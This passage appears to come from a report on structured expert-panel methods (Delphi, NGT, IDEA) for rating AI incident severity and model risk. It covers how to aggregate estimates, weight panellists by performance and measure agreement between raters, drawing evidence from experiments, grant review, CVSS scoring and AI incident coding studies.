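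Alternatively, the analyst can turn each panellist's answers into a full probability distribution and average the probabilities for each possible cost. In the example, the combined distribution has one peak around $150,000 and another around $900,000, with very little between them. A decision-maker can then see that the panel is split, perhaps over whether customers will make claims.

Averaging the limits also tends to produce ranges that are too narrow. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues compared the methods on eight groups from the reef study, using ranges that should have contained the truth 90% of the time. The typical group's range contained it 77% of the time with averaged limits, compared with 85% for the methods that average probabilities. Hemming's slides, *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*,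 cite a larger review in which averaged limits passed a statistical test of calibration in only 18 of 33 studies. The guide still recommends averaging the limits because it is simple. That is reasonable for a feedback graph, but the method is likely to mislead at the upper end of the range, which matters most to a panel judging whether a model could cause severe harm.

### Weighting panellists by their test results

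Some panels give more weight to members who have proved better at estimating. The best-known way to do this is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke published in 1991. Panellists first answer test questions, usually 10 to 15, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. For each question they give three figures, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These figures create four bands. If a panellist is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

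The analyst compares these ideal shares p with the observed shares s by calculating

D = Σ s × ln(s/p)

over the four bands. For N test questions, 2 × N × D approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom if the panellist is well calibrated. Her statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would get a result at least this far from the ideal by chance. The analyst multiplies it by an information score, which is higher when her distributions are more concentrated, and the product determines her weight.

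Suppose the true answers to ten questions fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across one panellist's bands. Her D is 0.044, and her statistical accuracy is 0.83. A colleague's counts are 2, 3, 4 and 1, which give him a statistical accuracy of 0.31. Suppose also that his information score is 1.5 and hers is 1.0, because he gives narrower ranges. Multiplying each panellist's accuracy by their information score gives 0.83 for her and 0.47 for him, so she gets 64% of the weight and he gets 36%.

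A single test question made most of that difference, and with so few questions, luck can easily decide who gets more weight. Hemming and colleagues point out in the weighting paper that someone whose middle figure was exactly right on nine questions out of ten would fail the test, with a statistical accuracy of about 0.003, because exact hits all count as falling in the second band. That will almost never happen, but it shows that the score rewards well-spread uncertainty rather than closeness to the truth.

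Performance weighting has several variants. Analysts can calculate the information score separately for each question, or give no weight to anyone below a cutoff, and then choose the version that does best on the test questions. One or two people can end up with all the weight. Performance weighting doesn't always improve the result, but analysts can at least check their choice against the test questions.

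An AI panel would need good test questions, and these are hard to find. They should draw on the same knowledge as the questions the panel will actually rate, and panellists shouldn't be able to look up or easily guess the answers. The panel might use the final costs of earlier incidents that the laboratory never published, or evaluation results that it is about to release. Skill at judging probabilities is even harder to test. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, explain that scores for probabilities are unstable, so measuring skill takes many more test questions. They try substitutes, such as giving more weight to people who show better reasoning or more willingness to change their minds. In their review of elicitation methods, Hanea and colleagues advise against basing weights on self-ratings, colleagues' ratings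 or citation counts, so a chair's vote should not count double because of rank.

### Why severity levels are harder to average than costs

Dollars have a fixed size, so the mean of five cost estimates has a clear meaning, even if the median is sometimes a better choice. But the numbers on a severity scale only put the levels in order, so the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

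The numbers assigned to the levels can change which of two incidents has the worse mean rating. Suppose that five panellists all rate incident A at 3, while incident B gets 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4. The means are 3 and 2.8, so A looks worse. If the same five levels are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps their order and is arguably closer to how fast the harm grows, A's mean becomes 4 and B's becomes 5.2. B now looks worse, although the panellists' judgements are the same. B has the higher median under both numberings.

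In the money column of MIT FutureTech's table, a loss of $100,000 is level 2 and a loss of $1 billion is level 4. The mean of the levels is 3, but the mean of the losses is about $500 million, which is level 4. Averaging levels therefore understates the rare, very large harms that these panels are meant to identify. More broadly, Hemming and colleagues note in the reef study that critics find category scales vague and likely to produce inconsistent or value-laden judgements.

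People still average scores. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants used IDEA to score emerging issues, discuss them and score them again, and the organisers aggregated the second scores mathematically. A rough average does little harm when the aim is to pick out topics worth watching, but it is harder to defend when a 4 triggers a pause in deployment and a 3 doesn't. A panel whose ratings have such consequences should report the median along with every individual rating.

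Panellists could also split 100 points among the five levels, as MIT FutureTech's experts did. If the points stand for probabilities, the panel can average them level by level and report, for example, a 30% chance of level 4 or above. This method suits harm that hasn't happened yet. For a past incident, the points would mix doubts about the facts with doubts about what the scale means, so the panel would need a separate question for each.

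### What IDEA adds to NGT

The estimation version of NGT, estimate-talk-estimate, has the same backbone as IDEA: a private estimate, a discussion, a revised private estimate and a calculation.

| | Delphi | Estimation NGT | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | By questionnaire | In silence, in the same room | After independent research, with a range |
| What panellists then see | A summary and selected comments | All the estimates | All the estimates and ranges, under codenames, with comments |
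| Discussion | None in the original form | In person | In person or remote |
| Final result | Median or another summary | Combined estimate | Combined estimate and range |

Compared with NGT, IDEA adds a set procedure for asking for ranges and putting them on a common scale, a period of independent research, and codenames. It also narrows the purpose of the discussion to clarifying meanings and testing the evidence. Performance weighting is optional. An NGT panel could adopt all of these features, and it would then in effect be running IDEA. Results from experiments on one format should therefore carry over fairly well to the other, except where they depend on the ranges or on anonymity.

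In a small panel, the discussion can reveal who made which first estimate, as it can in NGT, even if the panel uses codenames. The revised estimates are easier to keep anonymous because nobody has to defend them afterwards.

### Should experts give probabilities at all?

Delphi and the IDEA protocol assume that panellists can give a meaningful number. Lohn, a researcher at CSET, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that for the most serious AI risks, a single probability obscures more than it conveys. Lohn distinguishes randomness, such as which side of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is written on the sides.

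Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank. Based on those three sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. Only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides are known to be blank, so a star remains possible to a degree of 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. Belief and Plausibility differ because you haven't seen the other three sides. If you had seen all six, both would equal the probability.

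In Lohn's scheme, an expert divides her confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. Her probability is C/(C + N). An expert who assigns 0.25, 0.75 and 0 has a probability of 25%, and so does one who assigns 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. A Delphi sheet would show 25% for both, even though the first thinks she has all the relevant evidence and the second thinks she has almost none.

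That is a weakness of single numbers, which ranges partly fix. Asked about the die in IDEA's format, a panellist could answer 1/6, 4/6 and 1/3, the same three figures that Lohn derives. But for one-off events it isn't clear what the lowest and highest probabilities mean. Hanea and colleagues recommend using only the best estimate in later calculations. They say the idea that giving limits improves this estimate is sensible but hasn't been tested enough.

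Lohn's alternative is harder to use when several experts' judgments have to be combined. In his example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is certainty that nothing will happen, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange and varied results and calls this an important shortcoming. The choice between a mean and a median seems minor by comparison.

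Probabilities also have practical advantages for a panel. They are more precise than a word like "likely", which can mean 55% to one reader and 90% to another. A probability can be used directly to calculate expected harm, and if it becomes clear whether the event happened, anyone can score the forecast. The usual measure, the Brier score, is in its simplest form the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Lohn says accuracy isn't the main reason for moving away from probability, and he hopes catastrophes will stay too rare to show which approach is more accurate.

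He advises policymakers to keep the probability question and to ask two more: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? He also accepts that ordinary probability methods often suit cyber intrusions, which are common enough to produce statistics. An IDEA panel could add both questions to the form where panellists write their reasons. Suppose two panellists say 25%, one because the model failed most of a thorough set of tests and the other because nobody has run the right tests. The laboratory should then run the missing tests before it acts on the average.

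## Which format gives the most accurate judgements?

In most experiments, structured formats do slightly better than open discussion, but none consistently beats the others. Much of the gain comes from averaging private estimates, which requires no discussion. The evidence comes mostly from students answering factual questions, volunteers forecasting world events, and people with some knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef predicting its condition. No participant in these studies rated an AI incident or a model.

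### Delphi and NGT against open discussion

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed the experiments published up to then. Delphi groups did better than open discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. Graefe and Armstrong removed two papers that didn't measure accuracy on numerical estimates, which left three studies where Delphi did better, one where it did worse, and two ties.

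These counts are too small to be strong evidence. If the two formats were equally good, Delphi would still win at least five of six decided studies 11% of the time, and at least three of four 31% of the time. The counts also don't show how large each win was. Rowe and Wright add that the typical laboratory Delphi differs in important ways from the original idea, which makes it hard to generalise about the method.

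RAND's early experiments gave a similar result. Delphi groups were more accurate than face-to-face groups on 13 of 20 questions, which Seaver calls marginal support at best. If the two formats were equally accurate, Delphi groups would do at least this well about 13% of the time by chance.

Graefe and Armstrong ran a larger test. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, mostly of four to six people, with eleven groups for each of four methods. The fourth method was a prediction market, in which participants trade contracts and the final price serves as the group's estimate. Every group estimated ten percentages. One was the share of Americans aged 65 and over in 2000, and the question included the share in 1900 (4.1%).

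| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| NGT | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
| Open discussion | 7.21 |

Delphi's average error was 22% smaller than that of open discussion, but the overall differences weren't statistically significant, so they could be due to chance. With only eleven groups per method, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of this size. On individual questions, Delphi was significantly better than open discussion twice and never significantly worse, while NGT was significantly better once and significantly worse once.

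The prediction markets did significantly worse than open discussion on three questions and better on none. Graefe and Armstrong suspect this was because traders could buy and sell but couldn't tell one another why. If so, panellists need to see one another's reasons as well as their numbers.

### Delphi against NGT

The clearest result in favour of NGT comes from the 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues on judging sex from height. According to Seaver, the NGT groups came closest to the true values and the Delphi groups were the least accurate, worse even than the averages of people who had no contact with one another.

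Fischer later compared the same kinds of groups on a different task, forecasting first-year university students' grades, and found virtually no difference. He attributed much of the disagreement between his results and those of Gustafson and colleagues to how they had measured error. They scored likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more probable the evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is. Suppose both answers start out equally likely and the true ratio is 20 to 1. A group that estimates 40 to 1 is wrong by a factor of two, but the probability implied by its estimate is only slightly too high, at 97.6% instead of 95.2%.

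That objection is fair for grades, but weaker for an AI panel judging rare disasters. If the true chance that an attack succeeds is one in a thousand and the panel says two in a thousand, almost any score based on probabilities will treat the error as tiny, but the panel's estimate of expected harm will be twice what it should be. A measure of proportional error is arguably better for such questions, and NGT did best on that measure.

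The other comparisons don't add much support for NGT. Gough found in 1975 that NGT groups gave the best estimates on general knowledge questions, but Seaver thinks the differences were too small to justify preferring NGT. In Graefe and Armstrong's experiment, Delphi and NGT were only 0.3 percentage points apart.

Boje and Murnighan put 324 students in groups of three, seven or eleven and asked for three rounds of estimates on four problems. Graefe and Armstrong list the study as finding no difference between NGT and Delphi. In the 1978 working paper, however, NGT had significantly larger errors than both Delphi and the averaged estimates of people working alone. *Group Confidence Pressures in Iterative Decisions*, the version published in 1982, reports only that the averaged estimates of people working alone were somewhat more accurate than either format.

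NGT may not have caused those larger errors. One problem was to estimate the diameter of Jupiter, which is 86,800 miles. In the first round, before any discussion or feedback, the NGT groups' estimates averaged 154,000 miles and the Delphi groups' 95,990. The significant result combines all three rounds, so it includes differences that existed before anyone had used either method.

The later rounds were more worrying for both formats. By the third round, the NGT groups had moved to 198,600 miles and the Delphi groups to 173,100, and both had become more confident across the four problems. The Delphi groups did move towards the right answer on the problem about body weight, so feedback doesn't always make estimates worse. But a laboratory can't assume that a panel's estimate has improved just because its members are more confident in it.

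### How much of the gain comes from averaging?

Averaging estimates helps when some are too high and others too low. Suppose two panellists estimate a repair bill at $300,000 and $600,000, and it comes to $400,000. Their estimates are wrong by $150,000 on average, but the mean, $450,000, is wrong by only $50,000. If they had estimated $500,000 and $600,000, their average error would still be $150,000, and the mean, $550,000, would be wrong by the same amount. The mean's error is never larger than the average individual error, but averaging can't correct a mistake that everyone shares.

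A fair test of Delphi or NGT therefore compares it with the average of estimates from people who never communicate. Rowe and Wright found that Delphi was more accurate than such averages in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Chance alone would produce twelve or more wins in fourteen untied studies less than 1% of the time, so these results are better evidence for Delphi than its results against open discussion.

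More detailed experiments suggest that the extra gain is small. In Graefe and Armstrong's study, all three structured methods were more accurate than the students' individual first estimates, but only Delphi was significantly more accurate overall than a plain average of its members' first estimates.

Seaver's experiment provides an estimate of each part of the gain. Ten groups of four, mostly graduate students, used several formats in turn on different sets of questions. Each question had two possible answers, and participants chose one and gave the probability that they were right. The scoring rule gives 1 to a perfect forecaster and 0.5 to someone who always says 50%.

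| Judgement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One person's first estimate | 0.494 |
| Average of four first estimates | 0.562 |
| Average of four revised estimates after Delphi | 0.573 |
| Average of four revised estimates after NGT | 0.599 |
| Probability the group agreed on aloud | 0.556 |

The typical participant did slightly worse than someone who said 50% every time. Averaging four people's first estimates added 0.068 to the score. Exchanging information added another 0.015 across all formats, so averaging accounted for about four fifths of the total gain. NGT had the highest score in the table, but neither exchanging information nor the choice of format had a statistically significant effect.

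The exchange had mixed effects on another set of questions, in which participants gave a full probability distribution for an unknown percentage. Their best guesses followed the true answers more closely afterwards, but the groups' ranges, already too narrow, became narrower still. The truth should fall outside a 98% range 2% of the time, but it did so 15% of the time before the exchange and 22% afterwards. This is a serious failing for a panel estimating the worst a model could do, because the top of the range is often the figure that matters.

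Panellists are unlikely to notice these differences in accuracy. Boje and Murnighan's NGT groups gave the least accurate answers but rated their method the most effective. Participants in Graefe and Armstrong's study also rated NGT best on most points. A format that people enjoy is easier to introduce, but their approval is weak evidence of its accuracy.

### IDEA's record

No published experiment seems to have tested IDEA directly against Delphi or NGT. Hanea and colleagues wrote in a 2021 review that they knew of no experiment large enough to compare IDEA reliably with the other main protocols. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes IDEA and a modified Delphi among five methods for healthcare decisions but doesn't test them against one another. The available studies instead compare IDEA with individuals, simple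 averages, prediction markets and its own first round.

The forecasting evidence comes from the US intelligence tournament. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) reports that IDEA did well against both an equally weighted average and a prediction market. Some of the results weren't statistically significant, and the study may have been too small to detect important effects.

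Hanea, Burgman and colleagues used four years of tournament data in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. In groups of about ten, 150 participants forecast 155 events, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before April 2013. Most participants who revised their forecasts improved their average score. Those who posted more comments and shared more sources also had better scores, though keen participants may be better forecasters anyway.

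The study had no control group that estimated twice without a discussion in between, so a second look at the question could explain some or all of the improvement. Boje and Murnighan included people who reconsidered their answers alone. On average, those people moved towards the truth while the NGT and Delphi groups moved away from it, although the differences between the individual averages weren't significant. This makes the missing control group a more serious weakness, though it doesn't show that IDEA's discussions are useless.

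Two other findings are more favourable to discussion. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* examines whether panellists' errors stop cancelling out once they have talked. It finds that the tournament forecasts became only modestly less independent, and that a gain in group accuracy made up for this. The Good Judgment Project, the rival team that won the tournament, also let its forecasters discuss questions online and found that this improved their performance.

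In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on quantities by asking 76 participants in eight groups to estimate 14 future measurements, including water temperature, turtle strandings and the number of reefs with bleached coral. The group averages were almost always better than the individuals' estimates, and the second round improved both. Part of the benefit came from clearing up ambiguous wording.

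The benefit of clarifying what a question means should carry over well to AI panels. If a question asks how many users an incident affected, one panellist may count accounts and another may count people. They could argue about the evidence for an hour without noticing this difference, but comparing what they had counted could reveal it in a minute.

### What performance weighting adds

The measured benefits of performance weighting vary. In the 2017 tournament paper, Hanea and colleagues report that it improved the groups' forecasts. In the 2018 paper, the improvement was slight and not significant for a "super-group" of the previous year's best forecasters.

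The members of that super-group were chosen for their past performance. Super-groups beat the ordinary groups in every year that had one. Hanea and colleagues didn't find the difference statistically significant, but they take the pattern as evidence that past accuracy predicts future accuracy. A laboratory could apply this without calculating any weights, by recording its panellists' forecasts and inviting the most accurate panellists back.

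Credentials are a poor substitute for that record. In the reef study, some individuals did better than their group's average, but their credentials wouldn't have identified them in advance. Confidence isn't a reliable guide either. Among tournament participants who had answered at least 20 questions, Hanea and colleagues found little sign that those who gave narrower ranges were more accurate.

When Hemming and colleagues applied Cooke's weights to the reef estimates, the typical group's combined score rose from 0.41 with equal weights to 0.50 or 0.60 with the two best versions of Cooke's weights. The statistical accuracy part of the score stayed at 0.36, and the improvement came from more concentrated distributions, which raised the information part from 1.14 to roughly 1.6. Performance weighting therefore gave narrower ranges that were about as well calibrated, which would help a panel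 whose equally weighted range straddles a threshold.

Cooke's method was less useful for finding a single best figure. Under its two best versions, some groups' best estimates were less accurate than those of the middle-ranked individual. This isn't surprising, because the method rewards good ranges. But a panel that only needs a repair cost could write test questions and end up with a worse answer.

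Published success rates for performance weighting also depend on how researchers test it. When they scored the weights on the same questions used to set them, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 76 of 78 case studies. This test favours performance weighting, because the weights already reflect who happened to do well on those questions. When researchers set the weights on some questions and scored them on others, performance weighting won in 54 of 73 studies (74%), which is a better guide to what a new panel could expect.

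### When panellists know different facts

Averaging estimates can't combine facts that different people hold. Suppose all five members of a panel know about $400,000 of damage from an incident. One also knows that the backups are a month old, another that customers will make claims, and a third that a supplier has to replace some equipment. Each of these facts adds $300,000, so the full cost is $1.3 million. If they don't share these facts, three panellists estimate $700,000 and two estimate $400,000. The mean is $580,000 and the median is $700,000, both well below the full cost.

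Every estimate is far too low, although nobody has made an error of judgement. The panel would put the loss at level 2 in MIT FutureTech's table, when it belongs at level 3. The three panellists can all reach the right figure if they share what they know. No weighting of their estimates could produce that figure, because even the highest estimate is only $700,000.

Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups choose between candidates in a simulated political caucus. Each member read only part of the information, selected so that the best candidate looked worse than a rival. Between them, the members knew enough to identify the best candidate, but discussion reinforced their initial impressions, and the groups tended to choose whichever candidate most members had preferred at the start.

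One reason is that a fact known to everyone has more chances to come up. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all five panellists has an 83% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁵), compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. In the example above, the chance that all three of the separate facts come up is less than 3%. Panellists also tend to mention facts that support the view they already hold, which makes the problem worse.

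Structured formats should help when panellists know different things. NGT can give each panellist a turn to present reasons, and Delphi and IDEA can collect reasons in writing before panellists influence one another. Graefe and Armstrong expect structured methods to be substantially more effective when participants have new and useful information for one another, but they deliberately chose questions where this was unlikely. The small differences they found between formats are therefore weak evidence about how the formats would compare on a panel whose members know different things.

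Delphi facilitators often ask only the panellists with unusually high or low estimates to explain them. With estimates of $400,000, $400,000, $700,000, $700,000 and $700,000, nobody stands out, so all three facts could stay hidden. It would be safer to ask every panellist, "What do you know about this incident that the others may not?" The facilitator could also circulate these answers before the estimates, so that the panel doesn't settle on the most popular number before seeing the facts.

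### From almanac questions to a new model

Unlike a specialist judging whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, a student guessing what share of Americans were over 65 in 2000 has no special knowledge, no boss in the room and no stake in the answer. Graefe and Armstrong cite evidence that findings about calibration on general knowledge questions don't carry over to forecasts.

Some of these differences probably make structure look less valuable than it is. A security engineer, a biologist and a lawyer have more to tell one another than three students do, so they should gain more from a format that brings out their reasons. Graefe and Armstrong also note that their groups had no hierarchy, which favoured open discussion. They expect meetings to do worse where group pressure is stronger.

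But experts don't always know different things. If five specialists have similar training and all read the same evaluation report, they may have little to tell each other, and a discussion could mainly make them more confident, as it did with Boje and Murnighan's NGT groups. A laboratory that wants to benefit from discussion should choose people with different knowledge. Otherwise it may do just as well by averaging five private estimates.

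Experts may also have reasons to withhold information. Hanea and colleagues leave open whether their results hold where group members seek status or guard information. The tournament's volunteers had little to lose by sharing what they knew, but an engineer whose team built a safeguard that failed might leave out the most important fact. No format can force her to disclose it.

The benefit of averaging is the safest result to apply to expert panels because it follows from arithmetic. The mean of the panellists' estimates is never further from the truth than the panellists are on average, whether they are students or specialists. This holds for costs and probabilities, but not for severity ratings, which usually have no true value.

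The differences between formats are harder to establish, partly because experiments with real groups tend to have low statistical power and poor control, as Bolger, Rowe and colleagues note in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*. Each group of five provides only one group answer per question, so even Graefe and Armstrong's study of 227 students had only eleven groups per method.

A laboratory could learn more from its own panels with little extra work. Some of the figures they estimate will become known within months, such as repair bills, the time needed to restore a service, or a new model's score on a test it has not yet taken. The panel would discuss its first estimates before revising them for a random half of these questions, and each panellist would reconsider alone for the other half. After a few dozen questions, the laboratory could compare the errors and start to see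 whether discussion makes the estimates more accurate or only makes the panellists more confident in them.

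## Would a second panel give the same rating?

A laboratory can't use later events to check whether an incident was a 3, but it can find out whether that rating depended on who was on the panel. If five other specialists with the same file would have rated the incident 2, the original rating reflects the panel at least as much as the incident.

### Measuring agreement

Agreement can mean that members of one panel agree with one another, that two separate panels agree about the same case, or that one panellist gives the same rating she gave last year. Outsiders who rely on a rating mostly need separate panels to agree. Agreement within a panel is easier to see and much easier to produce, because the members can talk until they agree.

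Percentages make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two panels sort the same 20 incidents into "serious" (level 3 or above) and "not serious". Each panel calls four incidents serious, but only two of the four are the same. The panels agree on those two and on 14 that neither calls serious, which makes 16 out of 20, or 80%. But two panels that handed out the labels at random, at the same rates, would agree 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

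κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Krippendorff's alpha works much the same way and can be used with more than two raters. Here it is 0.39. By Krippendorff's convention, values above 0.80 are reliable and values from 0.67 to 0.80 support only tentative conclusions.

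On a scale with several levels, the analyst also has to decide how much more a three-level disagreement counts than a one-level disagreement. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two people rated the feasibility of seven AI governance measures on a four-point scale. They matched on five and were one level apart on two. Kappa was 0.53 if every mismatch counted equally, 0.63 if its weight grew with the distance between ratings, and 0.74 if it grew with the square of that distance. With only seven items, changing one rating would have moved the last figure by about 0.13. A panel should therefore choose the weighting before it sees any ratings, and also publish how many ratings matched.

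### Four panels and one pile of grant applications

Grant review offers the best evidence on separate panels, because several panels can score the same applications. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 people with experience reviewing for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and formed four panels of eight to twelve. The panels worked from a pool of 25 cancer research applications. Three members of a panel scored each application in advance, from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the half with the best average scores. After the discussion, the three reviewers announced their final scores, and the other members wrote theirs down privately, normally within the range of those three scores.

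The table shows Krippendorff's alpha at each stage.

| Scores | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, all applications | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Before discussion, only those discussed later | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| After discussion, the three reviewers | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| After discussion, the whole panel | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Discussion brought the ratings of each panel's members much closer together, but afterwards the panels agreed with one another no better than chance.

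Pier and colleagues' further conclusion, that the panels agreed less after discussion, is less certain. The fall from 0.23 to −0.05 compares all the applications with only the better half, and on the discussed applications alone, agreement between panels was about zero both before and after discussion. The twelve applications that at least two panels discussed provide better support. The gap between their highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points, a change that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

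Panels that start with the same rating can end with different ones. Two panels both gave one application an average of 3.0 before discussion, and one of them still had it at 3.0 afterwards. In the other, all three reviewers announced a 4. The chair said that the panel had raised "pretty serious concerns" and that a 4 was a very high score. The three reviewers then changed to a 5, one after another.

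In that exchange, the panel agreed on what a 4 means without learning anything new about the application, and the other panel had agreed on a different meaning. Pier and colleagues found that panels whose members challenged one another's scores more often also changed their scores more often, although four panels are far too few to establish a pattern. An AI panel that debates whether a loss of control "counts as" a 3 is also settling a definition, and its members will probably leave more confident in one that nobody outside the panel shares.

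Agreement within panels can increase the distance between them. Suppose individual ratings of an incident vary around a common average with a standard deviation of one level. If two panels of five each average their members' private ratings, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.63 levels. If the members of each panel instead talk until they all adopt one randomly determined member's view, the standard deviation is 1.41 levels, so the two unanimous panels are typically more than twice as far apart.

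Real discussions also correct mistakes, so they needn't end this badly. But a Finnish experiment found no benefit from discussion either. According to Pier and colleagues, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that reviewed the same 65 health research applications. The evaluations were no more reliable after discussion than when the reviewers worked independently.

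Averaging more people should help as long as their errors are independent. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* puts the reliability of a single reviewer in the Finnish experiment at about 0.23. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k such reviewers, which is the correlation to expect between the averages of two panels of that size:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

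With r = 0.23, the average of five reviewers' ratings has a reliability of 0.60, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.75. An average of five private ratings would be usable for sorting cases roughly, but too unreliable to be the only basis for choosing between a 3 and a 4 for an incident.

Some grant reviewers agree more than this. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of a large European fellowship programme, found high agreement among reviewers both before and after they met. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that several studies with low reliability compared only good applications, such as the top 18%, and that a later analysis of full ranges found better agreement. When all the cases are similar, even small disagreements are large compared with the differences between cases. A panel that rates only AI incidents already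 flagged as serious would have the same problem.

### Severity scores for software flaws

Grant reviewers rate promise, so studies of severity ratings are a closer match for incident panels. Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The rater answers eight set questions, such as whether an attack needs a victim to do something, and a formula turns the answers into a score and one of five severity bands, from "none" to "critical". CVSS is therefore more structured than a scale with a one-line description for each level.

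Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each. One question asks whether a flaw affects anything beyond the component that contains it. For each of the five flaws on which they analysed this question, about 60% of participants said no and 40% said yes. The researchers focused on questions that experts had described as troublesome, so their results probably overstate the disagreement in everyday use.

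Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their flaws again, mixed in with two new ones. The severity band changed in 51 of the 118 repeat ratings (43%), and 68% of the participants changed at least one. The band rose 27 times and fell 24 times, so people hadn't become stricter or more lenient overall. Some of the disagreement between raters is therefore noise rather than a difference of opinion, because the same person might have answered differently on another day. Averaging over a panel should reduce it.

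Neither years of using CVSS nor attending an official course made a measurable difference to how many answers were correct, but consulting the documentation while scoring did. About 30% of participants had never read it. For one common flaw, in which an attacker plants malicious code in a web page, the guide counts visiting the page as an action by the victim. Only 58% of participants scored it that way, apparently because many didn't know the rule.

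Even with a formula, people can start with the rating they want. One participant admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily because it forced a low score.

### When experts disagree on principle

Medicine has severity scales with carefully worded levels. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used the World Health Organization's five levels, from no harm to death, to rate the harm that bad medical advice could do. The top level applies if, "on the balance of probabilities", the incident caused death or brought it forward in the short term. That phrase sets how sure raters have to be, which MIT FutureTech's table of AI harms doesn't do.

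Good wording may not be enough if raters disagree about what they are protecting. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports on three experts who rated the safety of mental-health AI. Their agreement on severity was about zero (alpha −0.001), and they disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes. Alpha was −0.20 for whether the AI kept to proper boundaries and gave ethical disclaimers, because the other experts tended to score low when one scored high. The experts had different views of what such an AI should be allowed to do.

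Three raters is a very small sample, but the pattern resembles the argument over Anthropic's visa filings, where the two sides disagreed about what a severity rating measures. When views differ this much, a different mix of experts would give a different rating.

### Agreement on AI incidents

Researchers have recently begun to measure how well people agree when they classify AI incidents, mostly by type rather than severity. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents involving children and compared two coders on a random 150 before they settled their differences. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for what had gone wrong. Agreement was lowest, with a kappa of 0.58, for a flag marking a plausible worst case where the reports couldn't confirm the full harm. Of the three judgements, this is the closest to rating a near miss.

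Some of their cases show why even choosing the category of harm can be hard. An AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues classified this as lost freedom rather than physical harm because nobody was injured. A panel that chose physical harm would use a different column of the severity table and could easily reach a different level.

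Raters can disagree even about whether an incident belongs in the count. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) had three or four people decide whether incidents matched a precisely worded question. Average kappa between pairs was 0.56 for injuries and damage involving self-driving cars and 0.68 for chatbots that encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. The raters also recorded severity, but the paper doesn't report how well they agreed on it. MIT says its language-model classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it doesn't publish either figure on the tracker's page.

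Harm seems easier to classify than its cause. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs by AI agents. On average, they matched the reference label for harm 85% of the time and the label for how the agent had failed 67% of the time. An incident panel rating both the harm and the hazard behind it should expect more trouble with the hazard.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) gives more encouraging results for severity. It tested whether other raters would reproduce one rater's severity bands for 25 threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. They did so in 111 of 120 ratings. Alpha was 0.80, but its 95% interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98, so the true figure could be anything from poor to nearly perfect. The raters used a scoring system to judge described threats, which is probably easier than judging a messy incident from partial logs.

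### Better descriptions or a better format?

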